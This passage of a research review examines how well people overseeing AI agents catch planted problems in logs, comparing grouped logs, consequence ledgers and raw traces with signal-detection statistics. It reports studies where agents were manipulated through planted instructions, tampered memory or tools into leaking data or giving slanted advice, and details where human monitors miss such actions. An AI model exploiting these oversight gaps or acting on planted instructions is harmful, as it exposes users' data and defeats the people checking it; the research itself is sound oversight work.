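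Most of the evidence on rare problems comes from visual search, in which people look for a target in an image such as a medical scan or a picture of baggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between targets that appeared in about half of the images and targets that appeared in 30% or fewer. People were much more reluctant to report rare targets. Their criterion for reporting a target shifted by 1.80 standard deviations, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. The practical effect can still be large. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets people missed quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

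This could happen without any loss of ability. In an invented example, readers with a d′ of 1.5 and no leaning either way catch 77% of problems and refuse 23% of sound runs. If they become more reluctant to refuse runs and c rises to 0.75, they catch only 50% of problems and refuse 7% of sound runs, although their d′ is still 1.5. A study with an even mix of runs could therefore overstate how many problems the same readers would catch at work.

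False alarms also matter more when problems are rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs contain a problem, the two groups in the earlier table would each catch 8, but readers of the raw log would refuse 396 sound runs and readers of the grouped log would refuse 99.

It is unclear how far the findings on visual search apply to logs. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Users of agents seldom get such feedback, since they may never find out about a public link they overlooked. Showing people more problems is not a simple fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a test of seven remedies for missed targets. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms.

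Instructions can shift the threshold too. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. A warning that "some of these runs contain errors" might shift log readers' threshold in the same way. It could also raise their d′, because a suspicious reader can open more groups and find actions she would otherwise never have seen, whereas jurors all hear the same evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of hidden defects by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), one programmer reported checking more thoroughly after suspecting "a trap".

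An instruction such as "Check who can open the folder" reveals more than a general warning because it shows readers where to look, as a quiz question about permissions would.

### Flagging, locating, explaining and fixing

A reader may refuse the invoice run because copying a link looks odd to her, and this counts as a detection even if she misunderstands the error. When asked which action was wrong, she points to the copying at action 11 instead of the access settings at actions 9 and 10. When asked what the problem is, she says the message might have gone to the wrong Dana. She proposes deleting the message, but anyone with the link could still edit the folder. The right remedy is to limit access to Dana.

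Suppose 100 readers see this run. Eighty refuse it, 50 of them point to action 9 or 10, 40 can explain what is wrong, and 30 choose the right remedy. A study that recorded only refusals would report a success rate of 80%, although only 30% of readers could have repaired the damage. The false alarm rate helps detect this gap, because readers who refuse 40% of sound runs for harmless oddities probably refuse some problem runs for the same reasons.

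AI models show a similar gap between these abilities. In *VERSE*, models that read records of failed runs identified the kind of failure far more reliably than its location. When Hu and colleagues had agents take over runs that already contained an error, agents that noticed the error completed the task in 15.6% of runs on average, compared with 12.2% for agents that did not notice it. These results do not show how large the gap is for people, but they are a reason to measure each ability separately.

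A reader who guesses among the three steps of the grouped log has a one in three chance of locating the problem, while one who guesses among the 12 actions of the raw log has a one in 12 chance. To score location fairly, researchers can ask both readers to name an action, or give both credit for finding the right step.

They also need to decide which actions count as correct. Hu and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest action that the agent does not undo and without which it could still have completed the task. Scorers who apply this rule strictly might accept only action 9 and mark a reader wrong for naming action 10, even if she understood that strangers could edit the folder. Explanations are even harder to score. When people classified how the agents in *ATBench* had failed, they agreed 67.3% of the time. A study should therefore accept several reasonable answers and have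 more than one person score them.

### Scoring confidence

Readers who miss a problem may at least be unsure of their decision, and go back to check it. To measure this, researchers ask how likely readers think it is that each decision is right. In an invented example, one reader judges three runs:

| Decision | Stated chance of being right | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the run with the public link | 90% | Right | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
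| Approves a run with a missing invoice | 80% | Wrong | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| Approves a sound run | 60% | Right | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |

The simplest measure is mean confidence when wrong. She made only one mistake, with 80% confidence, so her mean is 80%. This is useful to compare with her mean confidence when right, which is 75%. She was surer of her mistake than of her correct decisions on average, so her doubts would not have led her back to the missing invoice.

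Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often people are right. This reader's average confidence was 77% and she was right 67% of the time, so she was overconfident by 10 percentage points. Three decisions are far too few to judge her calibration. With more data, researchers can check whether readers were right on about 80% of the decisions they made with about 80% confidence, and do the same at other confidence levels. An average over all levels can hide errors that cancel out, such as overconfidence on hard runs and underconfidence on easy ones.

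The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The reader's score is (0.01 + 0.64 + 0.16) ÷ 3 = 0.27. A perfect score is 0, and hers is slightly worse than the 0.25 she would have got by always saying 50%, which gives no information about which decisions are right. Most of her score comes from the missing invoice, because squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily.

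Hossain and colleagues treat a lower Brier score as a sign of better calibration, but the score also depends on accuracy. A reader who always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time scores 0.16, while one who always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, even though both are perfectly calibrated. If an interface helps readers make more correct decisions, their Brier score can therefore improve even though their confidence matches their accuracy no better.

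## How often do people miss planted problems in an agent's work?

People miss many of the problems that researchers plant in an agent's work, but the rate varies widely. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 39% of the hidden defects in an agent's code. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 8.6% of people noticed anything odd when researchers had tampered with their agent and the only protection was a general disclaimer.

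Neither study varied the log format, and neither did two others in which people supervised agents on websites, so none of the four can show whether grouped logs help. They do give a background rate of missed problems and show at what point people's checking fails.

### Silent and visible defects

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they looked closely at an agent's work only when something had visibly gone wrong. The researchers then gave 36 people six Python tasks each. In each task, a coding agent wrote one function, such as one that calculated what members owed after charges and refunds. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and run automatic checks. They could not move on until the code passed the checks, but the researchers told them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic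 functionality.

Each participant had two tasks with correct code, two with silent defects and two with visible failures. A silent defect broke one of the task's requirements, but the code still passed the checks. A visible failure made the checks fail, and a comment explained what was wrong.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, but a success rate for those tasks would mean little because nobody could continue until the checks passed. Of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, participants recognised 30 (42%) and fixed 28 (39%). The 28 were 26 of the recognised defects and two that the researchers did not count as recognised.

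The result depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed the code that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed the code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. A different selection of defects could easily have produced an average well above or below 39%. The result also depended on programming skill, with the six beginners fixing 17% of their silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixing 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

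The paper gives no false alarm rate for the correct code, so nobody can calculate d′ from its results. Four of every six tasks began with faulty code, probably a far higher share than users of a reliable agent would see. If the research on rare targets applies here, people would miss a larger share of silent defects in real work than in the study.

### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a person can oversee an agent. The table gives their definitions and the results for silent defects.

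| Oversight | What it means | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 | Confidence of 4 or 5 in 34 of 43 misses |
| Behavioural | What people visibly do to find evidence beyond the agent's initial output | Reading code, rereading requirements, running tests, questioning the agent | At least one such action, beyond the required check, in 65 of 71 tasks |
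| Effective | Whether people find and fix the defect | Fixed or not fixed | Fixed in 28 of 71 tasks |

Participants nearly always did some extra checking and were usually confident in the result, yet they left most of the silent defects in place. Someone who looked only at checking and confidence would have concluded that oversight was working well.

Confidence was almost useless for telling whether participants had fixed a defect. In the first three tasks, it averaged 4.3 when they had and 4.1 when they had not. Thoroughness ratings were more informative, but only when comparing ratings from the same person. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed it. People who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than people who gave themselves low ones.

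Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs, so the difference does not measure how much longer they spent looking. They also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they succeeded. This is a problem for studies that measure engagement by clicks or keystrokes, because a person who has stopped to think may look inactive.

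### Where the checks went wrong

In the refund task, a person can check the agent's work without learning anything about the defect. The agent's code should have subtracted refunds from each member's total, but it ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code might not reveal this. A test with a cancelled charge would be relevant to the task but would still miss the error. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should add up to zero, but she would then have to notice that the answer was wrong.

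Dissanayake and colleagues used logs, messages and video to trace how far participants got in each task. Their counts account for all 43 misses:

| Where the attempt stopped | Misses |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required one | 6 |
| Only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tests of a plausible risk that was not the defect | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect, which the participant misread | 5 |
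| Defect recognised but not successfully fixed | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 misses, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Only five misses clearly came from misunderstanding such evidence. But the faulty code was open in the editor throughout, and the researchers measured how participants' eyes moved, not which line they were reading. Some participants who ran only generic tests may have read the faulty line and seen nothing wrong with it, so the true share of failures to recognise a defect could be higher than the table suggests.

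Participants did better after seeing the results of their first three tasks. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, although they were no more likely to do extra checks. They seem to have targeted their checks better and understood the results better. The study can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of practice.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The 11 cases came from six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, a single good run could make someone who reviews many agent logs in a row less careful.

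### Noticing a compromised agent

Li and colleagues tested whether people would notice a problem when they had less reason to expect one than programmers, who know that code can contain bugs. They recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent users of AI, and gave each person three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or booking travel. In every task, the researchers tampered with what the agent read, its memory or one of its tools. Depending on the task, the agent then gave slanted advice, leaked private information or did poor work.

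Participants used the agent through a chat window, along with documents or an inbox where the task needed them. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing. Each participant had received one of three warnings:

| Warning | Noticed something odd |
|---|---|
| A general disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
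| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Even fewer people correctly described the deception. The paper's main figure is 2.7%, which seems to refer to the group with the disclaimer. With alerts, the figure appears to be 17.2%.

The numbers need some caution because the counts behind them are inconsistent. The method description gives three groups of about 100 people, but the results give groups of 183, 60 and 60. The percentages in the table imply that about 43 people noticed something, but another comparison in the paper gives 85. Some figures may be shares of tasks and others shares of people. Even 85 would be only 28% of the participants, so the finding that most people noticed nothing still holds, but the exact size of each warning's effect is uncertain.

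There is also no false alarm rate, because all nine tasks contained a deception. Part of the increase from 8.6% to 25.0% could therefore come from people being more willing to say "yes" or "unsure". But correct descriptions also appear to have increased, which suggests that some people did learn more.

Alerts helped most where participants could easily check the output. In a cover letter task, 40% noticed something with alerts, compared with 6.3% with the disclaimer. For travel bookings, the figures were 15% and 7.9%. Only about 20 people did each task with alerts, so 15% is about three people. Still, Li and colleagues' explanation is plausible. An interruption can make someone stop and look, but comparing travel options remains hard.

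People's accounts of their own habits did not predict their performance. Those who said beforehand that they often double-checked AI output noticed a problem 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.2% for everyone else. Li and colleagues also argue that technical expertise can make people more vulnerable, because experts judge the quality of the output but trust the agent's process. Their evidence for this is thin, because the 6.8% of technical experts and 9.6% of other participants who noticed something in the disclaimer group were only about five and 11 people. Dissanayake and colleagues found the opposite when the problem was in the participants' own field.

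### Watching an agent use a website

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 mock websites with one dark pattern each. Dark patterns are designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Twenty-two participants each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, on the other eight.

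Supervisors watched a recorded video of Operator's actions beside a text version of its plan. They could pause the video, approve Operator's actions by letting it play, or object by skipping the task.

Supervised runs avoided the dark pattern more often than people working alone on ten websites, equally often on four and less often on two. Averaged over all 16, avoidance was 85% with supervision and 72% without. Operator deserves much of the credit, however. When the researchers had tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five give a better idea of what the supervisors contributed:

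| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Supervisors averaged 54% across these five patterns, so they failed to avoid them almost half the time. Each figure comes from about 11 people, so the differences between individual patterns are unreliable.

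Supervisors could succeed in avoiding a dark pattern without noticing it. They often ended a task because Operator had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and this could count as success. Since every website contained a dark pattern, the study does not show how often the same caution would have led supervisors to stop a harmless run.

Supervisors also became less aware of the rest of the page, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Supervisors reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Four people said they had focused only on the product Operator selected and overlooked manipulative claims about other products. One of them accepted Operator's choice of trash bags, then returned to the website and realised the bags might be a smaller size than intended.

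The use of video may have contributed to this, because a video shows only what the agent opened, and a supervisor cannot scroll up or visit another tab to see what it passed over. Two participants missed alternatives in other tabs, which they could not have opened while watching. But a log has the same limitation, since it records the agent's path through a website and usually contains little about the options the agent ignored.

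### Preventing a problem or correcting it

Someone supervising a live agent can prevent a harmful action as well as correct one. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants tried four ways of dividing work between user and agent on live websites. The strategies differed in how users delegated the task and how closely they stayed involved.

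The choice of strategy more reliably affected whether users encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected them. Agents took such actions less often when they and users worked from a plan, but users of these plan-based strategies were not correspondingly better at stepping in once a problematic action became visible.

The two results need separate scores. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 40 of 100 runs under one strategy and in 20 of 100 under another, and users correct half of these actions in each case. The second strategy leaves 10 harmful actions uncorrected instead of 20, although its users are no better at correcting them. A researcher who counted only the uncorrected actions might conclude that the interface had made users more vigilant.

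Participants' comments suggested that to step in, they needed to have the controls and to realise that a particular moment called for a decision. In the invoice run, a "pause" button beside the access menu would be of little use to someone who saw the agent choosing "anyone with the link" as an ordinary part of sharing a folder.

A better log can help someone who reads it after the run recognise the public link and repair the damage, but by then the agent has already created the link. The log therefore has to improve the part of oversight that Chen and colleagues found harder to change.

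### Which misses could a different log prevent?

The simplest reason people miss a problem is that they don't look at the step containing it. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* described using spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues checked the first few items, found that they matched, and trusted the rest. A log reader who did the same in the invoice run would open the first group, see an ordinary search and approve everything. Grouping could help by making the whole list short enough to read, but only if the third label mentioned the public link.

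Dissanayake and colleagues traced many more of the misses (28 of 43) to participants looking for the wrong thing. These participants did extra checks, but the checks could not expose the defect. In the invoice run, this would be like counting the files in Archive without checking who could open it. Log format could help most with this kind of miss. A label such as "Gave anyone with the link edit access" shows the evidence to a reader who would not have thought to look for it. Raw logs also contain the evidence, but a reader has to pick it out, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people struggled to check an agent's work from detailed traces.

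Other readers see the evidence but do not recognise the problem. For example, they may think "anyone with the link" is a normal setting. Moving that log line into a group would not correct this assumption. Showing the setting beside the user's request might, because the reader could then compare "Dana" in the request with "anyone" in the setting. This would both rearrange the log and add a comparison, so a study would have to test the two changes separately.

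Sometimes the log contains no evidence of the problem. If a website has already ticked a box for sharing data and the agent leaves it ticked, there is no click to record, so neither a raw nor a grouped log would show the problem, though a screenshot or a list of final settings could. Similarly, if somebody has tampered with a document, the log may show only that the agent read it and gave an answer. The reader would have to check the document itself. An agent's own report is even less likely to help, since these reports leave out most of its actions.

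*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends that interfaces organise actions by goals and sub-goals instead of in time order, so that users can step in when the agent departs from their expectations. The recommendation is based on users' experiences of failures, not on a measured improvement in detection. Grouping by goal could reduce the number of problems users miss because they do not look or look in the wrong place, if the goal labels also describe consequences the user did not ask for.

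## Do organised views help people catch more problems than a chronological log?

Developers who used organised views reported more faults in failed runs than developers who read a chronological log. But when researchers gave both groups the same facts and asked them to approve or refuse an agent's requests, the gain was small and uncertain, and part of it came from people refusing more requests of every kind. Neither result shows that grouping actions by purpose helps, because the organised views also marked failed steps or stated what an action would lead to.

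Rearranging a log should help readers somewhat, even if the log gets no shorter. *Atlas* points out that the order of events may not match the reader's question. To compare two findings, a reader may have to move between distant entries and remember what each contained. Some participants in that study drew their own matrices and task graphs to avoid this.

### Finding faults in failed runs

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a view with three layers, similar to a grouped log with drill-down. The top layer is a table of the agents' plans and the actions in each plan, such as reading a document. It shows whether each action succeeded, failed or never started. Clicking on part of an action's progress opens the second layer, a list of the operations involved and a short summary of each result. The third layer contains the original log entries.

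The study used Magentic-One, a system in which a central agent plans and instructs other agents that browse the web, read files or write code. DiLLS prompts the system for information that an ordinary log often lacks, such as why it changed a plan and whether the latest operation made progress. DiLLS also summarises the operations afterwards.

Twelve developers of multi-agent systems each diagnosed two failed runs, one with DiLLS and one with a chronological log, and had 20 minutes for each. The researchers chose four runs in which Magentic-One had given a wrong answer, for example to a question about a table in a 2001 article. Each run appeared equally often with each interface.

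| Result | Chronological log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Failures that only one of a run's three readers reported | 50% | 17% |
| Failures that all three readers reported | 20% | 58% |

The differences in reported failures and in confidence were both statistically significant (p < 0.05). Multiplied by the 12 participants, the averages come to 44 reported failures with DiLLS and 27 with the log.

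DiLLS had the clearest advantage for two types of failure. One was faulty planning, where a plan could not fulfil the request or the agents revised it badly. The other was skipped actions, where the agents departed from their plan and left something out. To notice either, a reader has to compare the plan with what happened later. One participant said that doing this in the log meant constantly scrolling back and forth, and another had never realised that agents could skip a task.

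The remaining types were unclear or misdirected instructions to an agent, and operations that an agent did not complete successfully. A reader can often see these in a single log entry, so an overview has less to add. The missing invoice in the invoice run is closest to the last type, and the public link is also a fault in how the agent carried out a step. DiLLS therefore helped mainly with a different sort of problem from those in the invoice run. This fits Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' warning that summaries of several steps can hide execution errors.

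### Why more reported failures may not mean better detection

Every run in the DiLLS study had failed, and participants had to find out why. They did not have to decide whether anything was wrong, as a user does when an agent reports that it has finished. Without successful runs, there is also no false alarm rate, so nobody can calculate d′ from the study.

There was also no agreed list of failures to check the answers against. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they asked participants to support each reported failure with evidence. That probably discouraged wild guesses, but the 44 reports could still include harmless events or a single fault reported as two. One developer they interviewed before building DiLLS noted that later actions can make up for a failed one. A participant who reported a failed action of this kind would raise the DiLLS score without explaining the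 wrong answer.

The higher agreement between DiLLS users does not prove that organised views help people catch more problems. If three people see the same action marked as failed, they may all report it whether or not it mattered.

These marks are the main reason to doubt that the layers produced the result. Nine of the 12 participants said that the status of each action helped them decide where to look. The chronological log did not include these assessments, so DiLLS users had extra information as well as a better arrangement. In the invoice run, such marks would probably not have helped, because every step would have counted as completed.

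One participant did use drill-down to question a mark. She saw that the system had recorded progress even though a revised plan had found the same article as the previous plan and had again failed to extract the information. She opened the details and concluded that the agents had not taken their earlier attempts into account. She had to compare the mark with the actions beneath it to catch this problem.

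The order in which participants used the interfaces might have mattered too. The paper describes how the researchers balanced the runs, but not whether half of the participants started with DiLLS. If more people used it second, practice could explain some of the gain.

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) compared raw traces with reports that stated the cause of a failure and recommended a fix. Ten technical participants identified the cause correctly 42% of the time with the traces and 89% with the reports. For ten non-technical participants, the figures were 18% and 76%. The reports contained the answer, so the test largely measured whether people could read and repeat it. The paper, by a single independent researcher, also reports its data inconsistently. A table lists one planning failure among 32 failures, but the discussion puts planning failures at 43.8%.

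The VibeTrace quiz by Yan and colleagues gave readers similar help by marking failed actions in red. Participants could also infer from questions about where an error was that there was one, and the overall scores combine these questions with those about what the agent had done.

### Better at finding bugs, but not at answering questions

In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) had twelve participants use either the debugging tool of that name or a raw log, which they could open in any program. AgentStepper divides the record into two parallel conversations, one between the agent program and the language model, and one between the program and its tools. It summarises each message in a sentence, and the reader can open the full text.

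Participants identified 60% of bugs with AgentStepper and 17% with the raw log. But on questions about what an agent had done, they scored 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with the raw log. The summaries therefore probably didn't make the runs much easier to understand, although a study of twelve people could have missed a small effect.

It is more likely that other features helped with debugging. AgentStepper also shows how the code changed during the run, and lets developers pause the agent, step through its work and edit its instructions. These controls are especially useful when the bugs are in the program that operates the agent, as they were here. Checking whether an agent shared a folder correctly is a different task. In addition, AgentStepper shortens individual entries but does not group several actions under one purpose, so its result provides little evidence about grouped logs.

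### What the raw log adds

Developers who want summaries also want to see the details behind them. In *InconLens*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) consulted five experienced developers every two weeks for six months while designing a tool for comparing repeated runs of the same task. The developers asked for an overview from which they could reach individual messages, each agent's inputs and outputs, and the original log. One particularly wanted summaries to link to the log when errors occurred.

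InconLens organises runs by milestones, each of which is a piece of information that the agents need, such as a share price. An agent reaches the same milestone whether it gets the price from a website or through a script. This differs from grouping by purpose, because an agent's steps can be grouped under "look up the share price" even if it never finds the price, but it reaches the milestone only once it has the price.

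One of the five developers used InconLens to examine repeated failed attempts to rebalance an investment portfolio. An automatic summary showed that agents kept searching websites without making progress, although the software had reported no explicit error. The developer then opened the raw log and found that the websites had blocked the agents with a test to keep out bots. She suggested making the system recognise such a block and switch to a script to retrieve the data.

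The summary showed her where the runs were stuck, but she needed the log to learn why. With only the summary, she might have proposed better search terms, which would not have got past the block.

Five other experts later tried InconLens and said it saved time and made their work more systematic. They did not compare it with another view, and the researchers did not score their diagnoses for accuracy. The evaluation therefore shows what experienced developers like, and the case shows how a log can be useful, but neither establishes that people find more problems with InconLens.

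### The same facts in two arrangements

Hossain and colleagues ran the strongest test of arrangement, in which people approved or refused an agent's next action. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note contains planted instructions, which lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the auditor this file.

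The user has approved the auditor, and the file name is not suspicious. To see the problem, a reviewer has to connect the request with two earlier events, in which the agent selected the raw rows and wrote them to the file.

Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, six about unsafe requests and six about legitimate ones. That gave 960 decisions in total, with 120 of each kind per interface.

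| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 0.210 |
| Exact action | The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 0.187 |
| Chronological log | The user's restrictions and all events in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 0.164 |
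| Cumulative Consent Ledger | The same facts as the log, with related events linked and their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 0.143 |

The log and the ledger are matched on evidence, since both quote the user's restrictions, give the exact details of the pending action and include the full history. The ledger also highlights the events that bear on the action, lets the reader open them, and states their combined effect directly above the decision buttons. In the auditor example, the statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the agent would send this attachment to the auditor.

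This is not described as a violation in the statement, so the reader still has to compare the statement with "summary totals only". The reader could also have worked out the same consequence from the log. This is a tighter control than in *AgentGUI*, whose two interfaces covered the same categories of information.

Even so, a reader of the log has to notice that both earlier events concern the file in the request, while the ledger states that connection and highlights the events to read. The study compares the complete ledger with a plain log, so any benefit could come from the statement, the highlighting or both.

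Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points from the conventional prompt to the chronological log, and by another 8.3 points from the log to the ledger. This is a concern for grouped logs, which often hide information to save space. If readers don't open the right group, hiding the evidence may do more harm than the clearer arrangement does good.

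The effect of the arrangement is also uncertain. Hossain and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for repeated scenarios and repeated decisions by the same people. They estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They also estimated a 5.1-point gain in comprehension, with an interval from −4.1 to 14.8.

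The evidence for faster decisions is a little firmer. Participants decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). The Brier score was also better with the ledger, but participants made more correct decisions with it (80.8% compared with 77.5%), so the better score is not clear evidence of better calibration.

Each interface had only 20 users, so a few unusually careful or careless people could have affected the results. The researchers describe their analyses as exploratory and did not register them in advance.

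### Catching more or refusing more?

Participants who used the ledger refused 10 more unsafe requests than those who used the log, but they also refused two more legitimate ones. They may have become better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, or more willing to refuse anything that looked doubtful.

Hossain and colleagues do not report d′ or the criterion c, but both can be calculated from their pooled counts. The calculation below uses the formulas introduced for planted problems, with refusals of unsafe requests as detections and refusals of legitimate requests as false alarms.

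| Interface | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 54 of 120 | 10 of 120 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact action | 68 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 81 of 120 | 15 of 120 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 91 of 120 | 17 of 120 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Sensitivity rises and the criterion falls with each interface. People who saw more evidence were better at telling the requests apart and less inclined to approve them. Both changes also appear between the log and the ledger, which contain the same facts.

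Ledger users' greater readiness to refuse could account for 5 or 6 points of the 8.3-point drop in unsafe approvals, or about two-thirds. Better discrimination would account for the rest. If log users had kept their d′ of 1.60 but adopted the ledger users' lower threshold of 0.19, they would have refused about 73% of unsafe requests instead of 67.5%, and about 16% of legitimate ones instead of 12.5%.

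This split is only a rough guide. The difference in d′ is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.27 if all decisions are treated as independent. Each person made 12 decisions, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Pooling the counts also mixes people with different thresholds, so the d′ values do not describe a typical participant. The data are compatible with a real improvement in sensitivity, a change in threshold alone, or no effect of the ledger.

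Refusing more readily may be worthwhile when an unsafe action would do serious damage. But when unsafe requests are rare, people refuse more legitimate requests for each additional unsafe one they catch. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people refused requests at the same rates as in the study, they would approve about one fewer unsafe request with the ledger than with the log, and refuse about 16 more legitimate ones.

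### Where the gain appeared

Hossain and colleagues also compared the log and the ledger for different kinds of violation. The categories overlap, so one request can count in several rows.

| Kind of unsafe request | Approved with the log | Approved with the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Violation visible in the action itself | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Violation visible only in connection with earlier events | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
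| Request in a 12-step workflow | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violation that depends on a chain across several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The largest difference was in the 12-step workflows, where unsafe approvals fell from 33% to 22%. This makes sense, because connecting events takes more work in a longer log. Twelve steps is short compared with the *OSWorld-Pro* average of 55. The advantage might grow in longer workflows, but it could also shrink if the software had to compress a much longer history into one or two sentences.

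With the ledger, unsafe approvals fell by 9 percentage points for violations that involve earlier events and by 7.5 points for violations that people could see in the action itself. The ledger should have helped mainly with the first kind. A general increase in caution would produce similar drops for both, although the numbers are too small to rule out other explanations.

People approved 7 of 30 requests in both conditions when the violation depended on a chain across several steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed to explain such a chain, and they propose showing each link. For example, an agent might copy raw invoice rows into a spreadsheet, make a chart from it, and put the chart in a report. A reader told only that the report contains data from the invoices would not know whether the individual rows are still visible.

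Their explanation is plausible, but the figures do not clearly support it. Ledger users approved 23% of these requests, almost the same as their overall rate of 24%. Log users also approved 23%, well below their overall rate of 33%. The ledger's advantage disappeared because people did unusually well with the log, while their results with the ledger barely changed. With 30 decisions in each condition, this may be chance.

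### Purpose labels and consequence statements

The ledger result does not show that ordinary grouped logs help people catch more problems, because a consequence statement contains different information from a purpose label. A purpose label gives the reason for an action, while a consequence statement describes what the action will change or how it will use the results of earlier actions.

The table shows how the two would describe actions that might look harmless in a log. The labels and the last two consequences are illustrative.

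| Action in the log | Purpose label | Consequence statement |
|---|---|---|
| Send report.csv to the auditor | Send the auditor the report | The auditor will receive raw invoice rows |
| Share Archive with Dana | Give Dana the invoices | Dana will also be able to open the payroll file, which the agent moved to Archive earlier |
| Run setup.py | Set up the project | The script will delete the old project folder |

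If report.csv contained only totals, the consequence statement in the first row would change, because it depends on what went into the file, but the purpose label would stay the same.

Raw commands, like purpose labels, can fail to show how an action affects the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of the 290 reports it examines to approval prompts that showed commands rather than their effects on files. One prompt asked for permission to run a setup script. The command was short and looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run. A raw log would record this command accurately, and a grouped log might label it "Set up the project", but neither would show what the script did to the user's files.

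Consequence statements are harder to produce than purpose labels. An agent can supply its own reason for an action, as Google's Gemini models do. The ledger relies on separate software that records the agent's tool calls and their effects without using the agent's own description of them. The software also tracks each file's origins. If the agent writes a new file after reading three others, the software records all three as possible sources, even if the agent copied text from only one. This cautious rule keeps the software from losing track of sensitive data, but it can also link a file to data the file doesn't contain.

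Participants in the user study saw correct statements, so their results do not depend on how well this software works. Hossain and colleagues tested the software separately on 120 unsafe requests, and it identified 107. It found 86.2% of violations that depended on earlier events, but only 60.0% without the links between files and their sources. When a general rule about sensitive actions replaced the user's own restrictions, it found 37.5% of these violations, and false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120 legitimate requests.

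The restrictions in the study were explicit, but many real requests are less precise. Someone who asks an agent to "share the folder with Dana" may not think to add "and nobody else". The software could still report that anyone with the link can edit Archive, since this is true whatever the user wanted. But without a stated restriction, it would have to select that fact from everything else that changed.

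## Do summaries make people more confident without making them more accurate?

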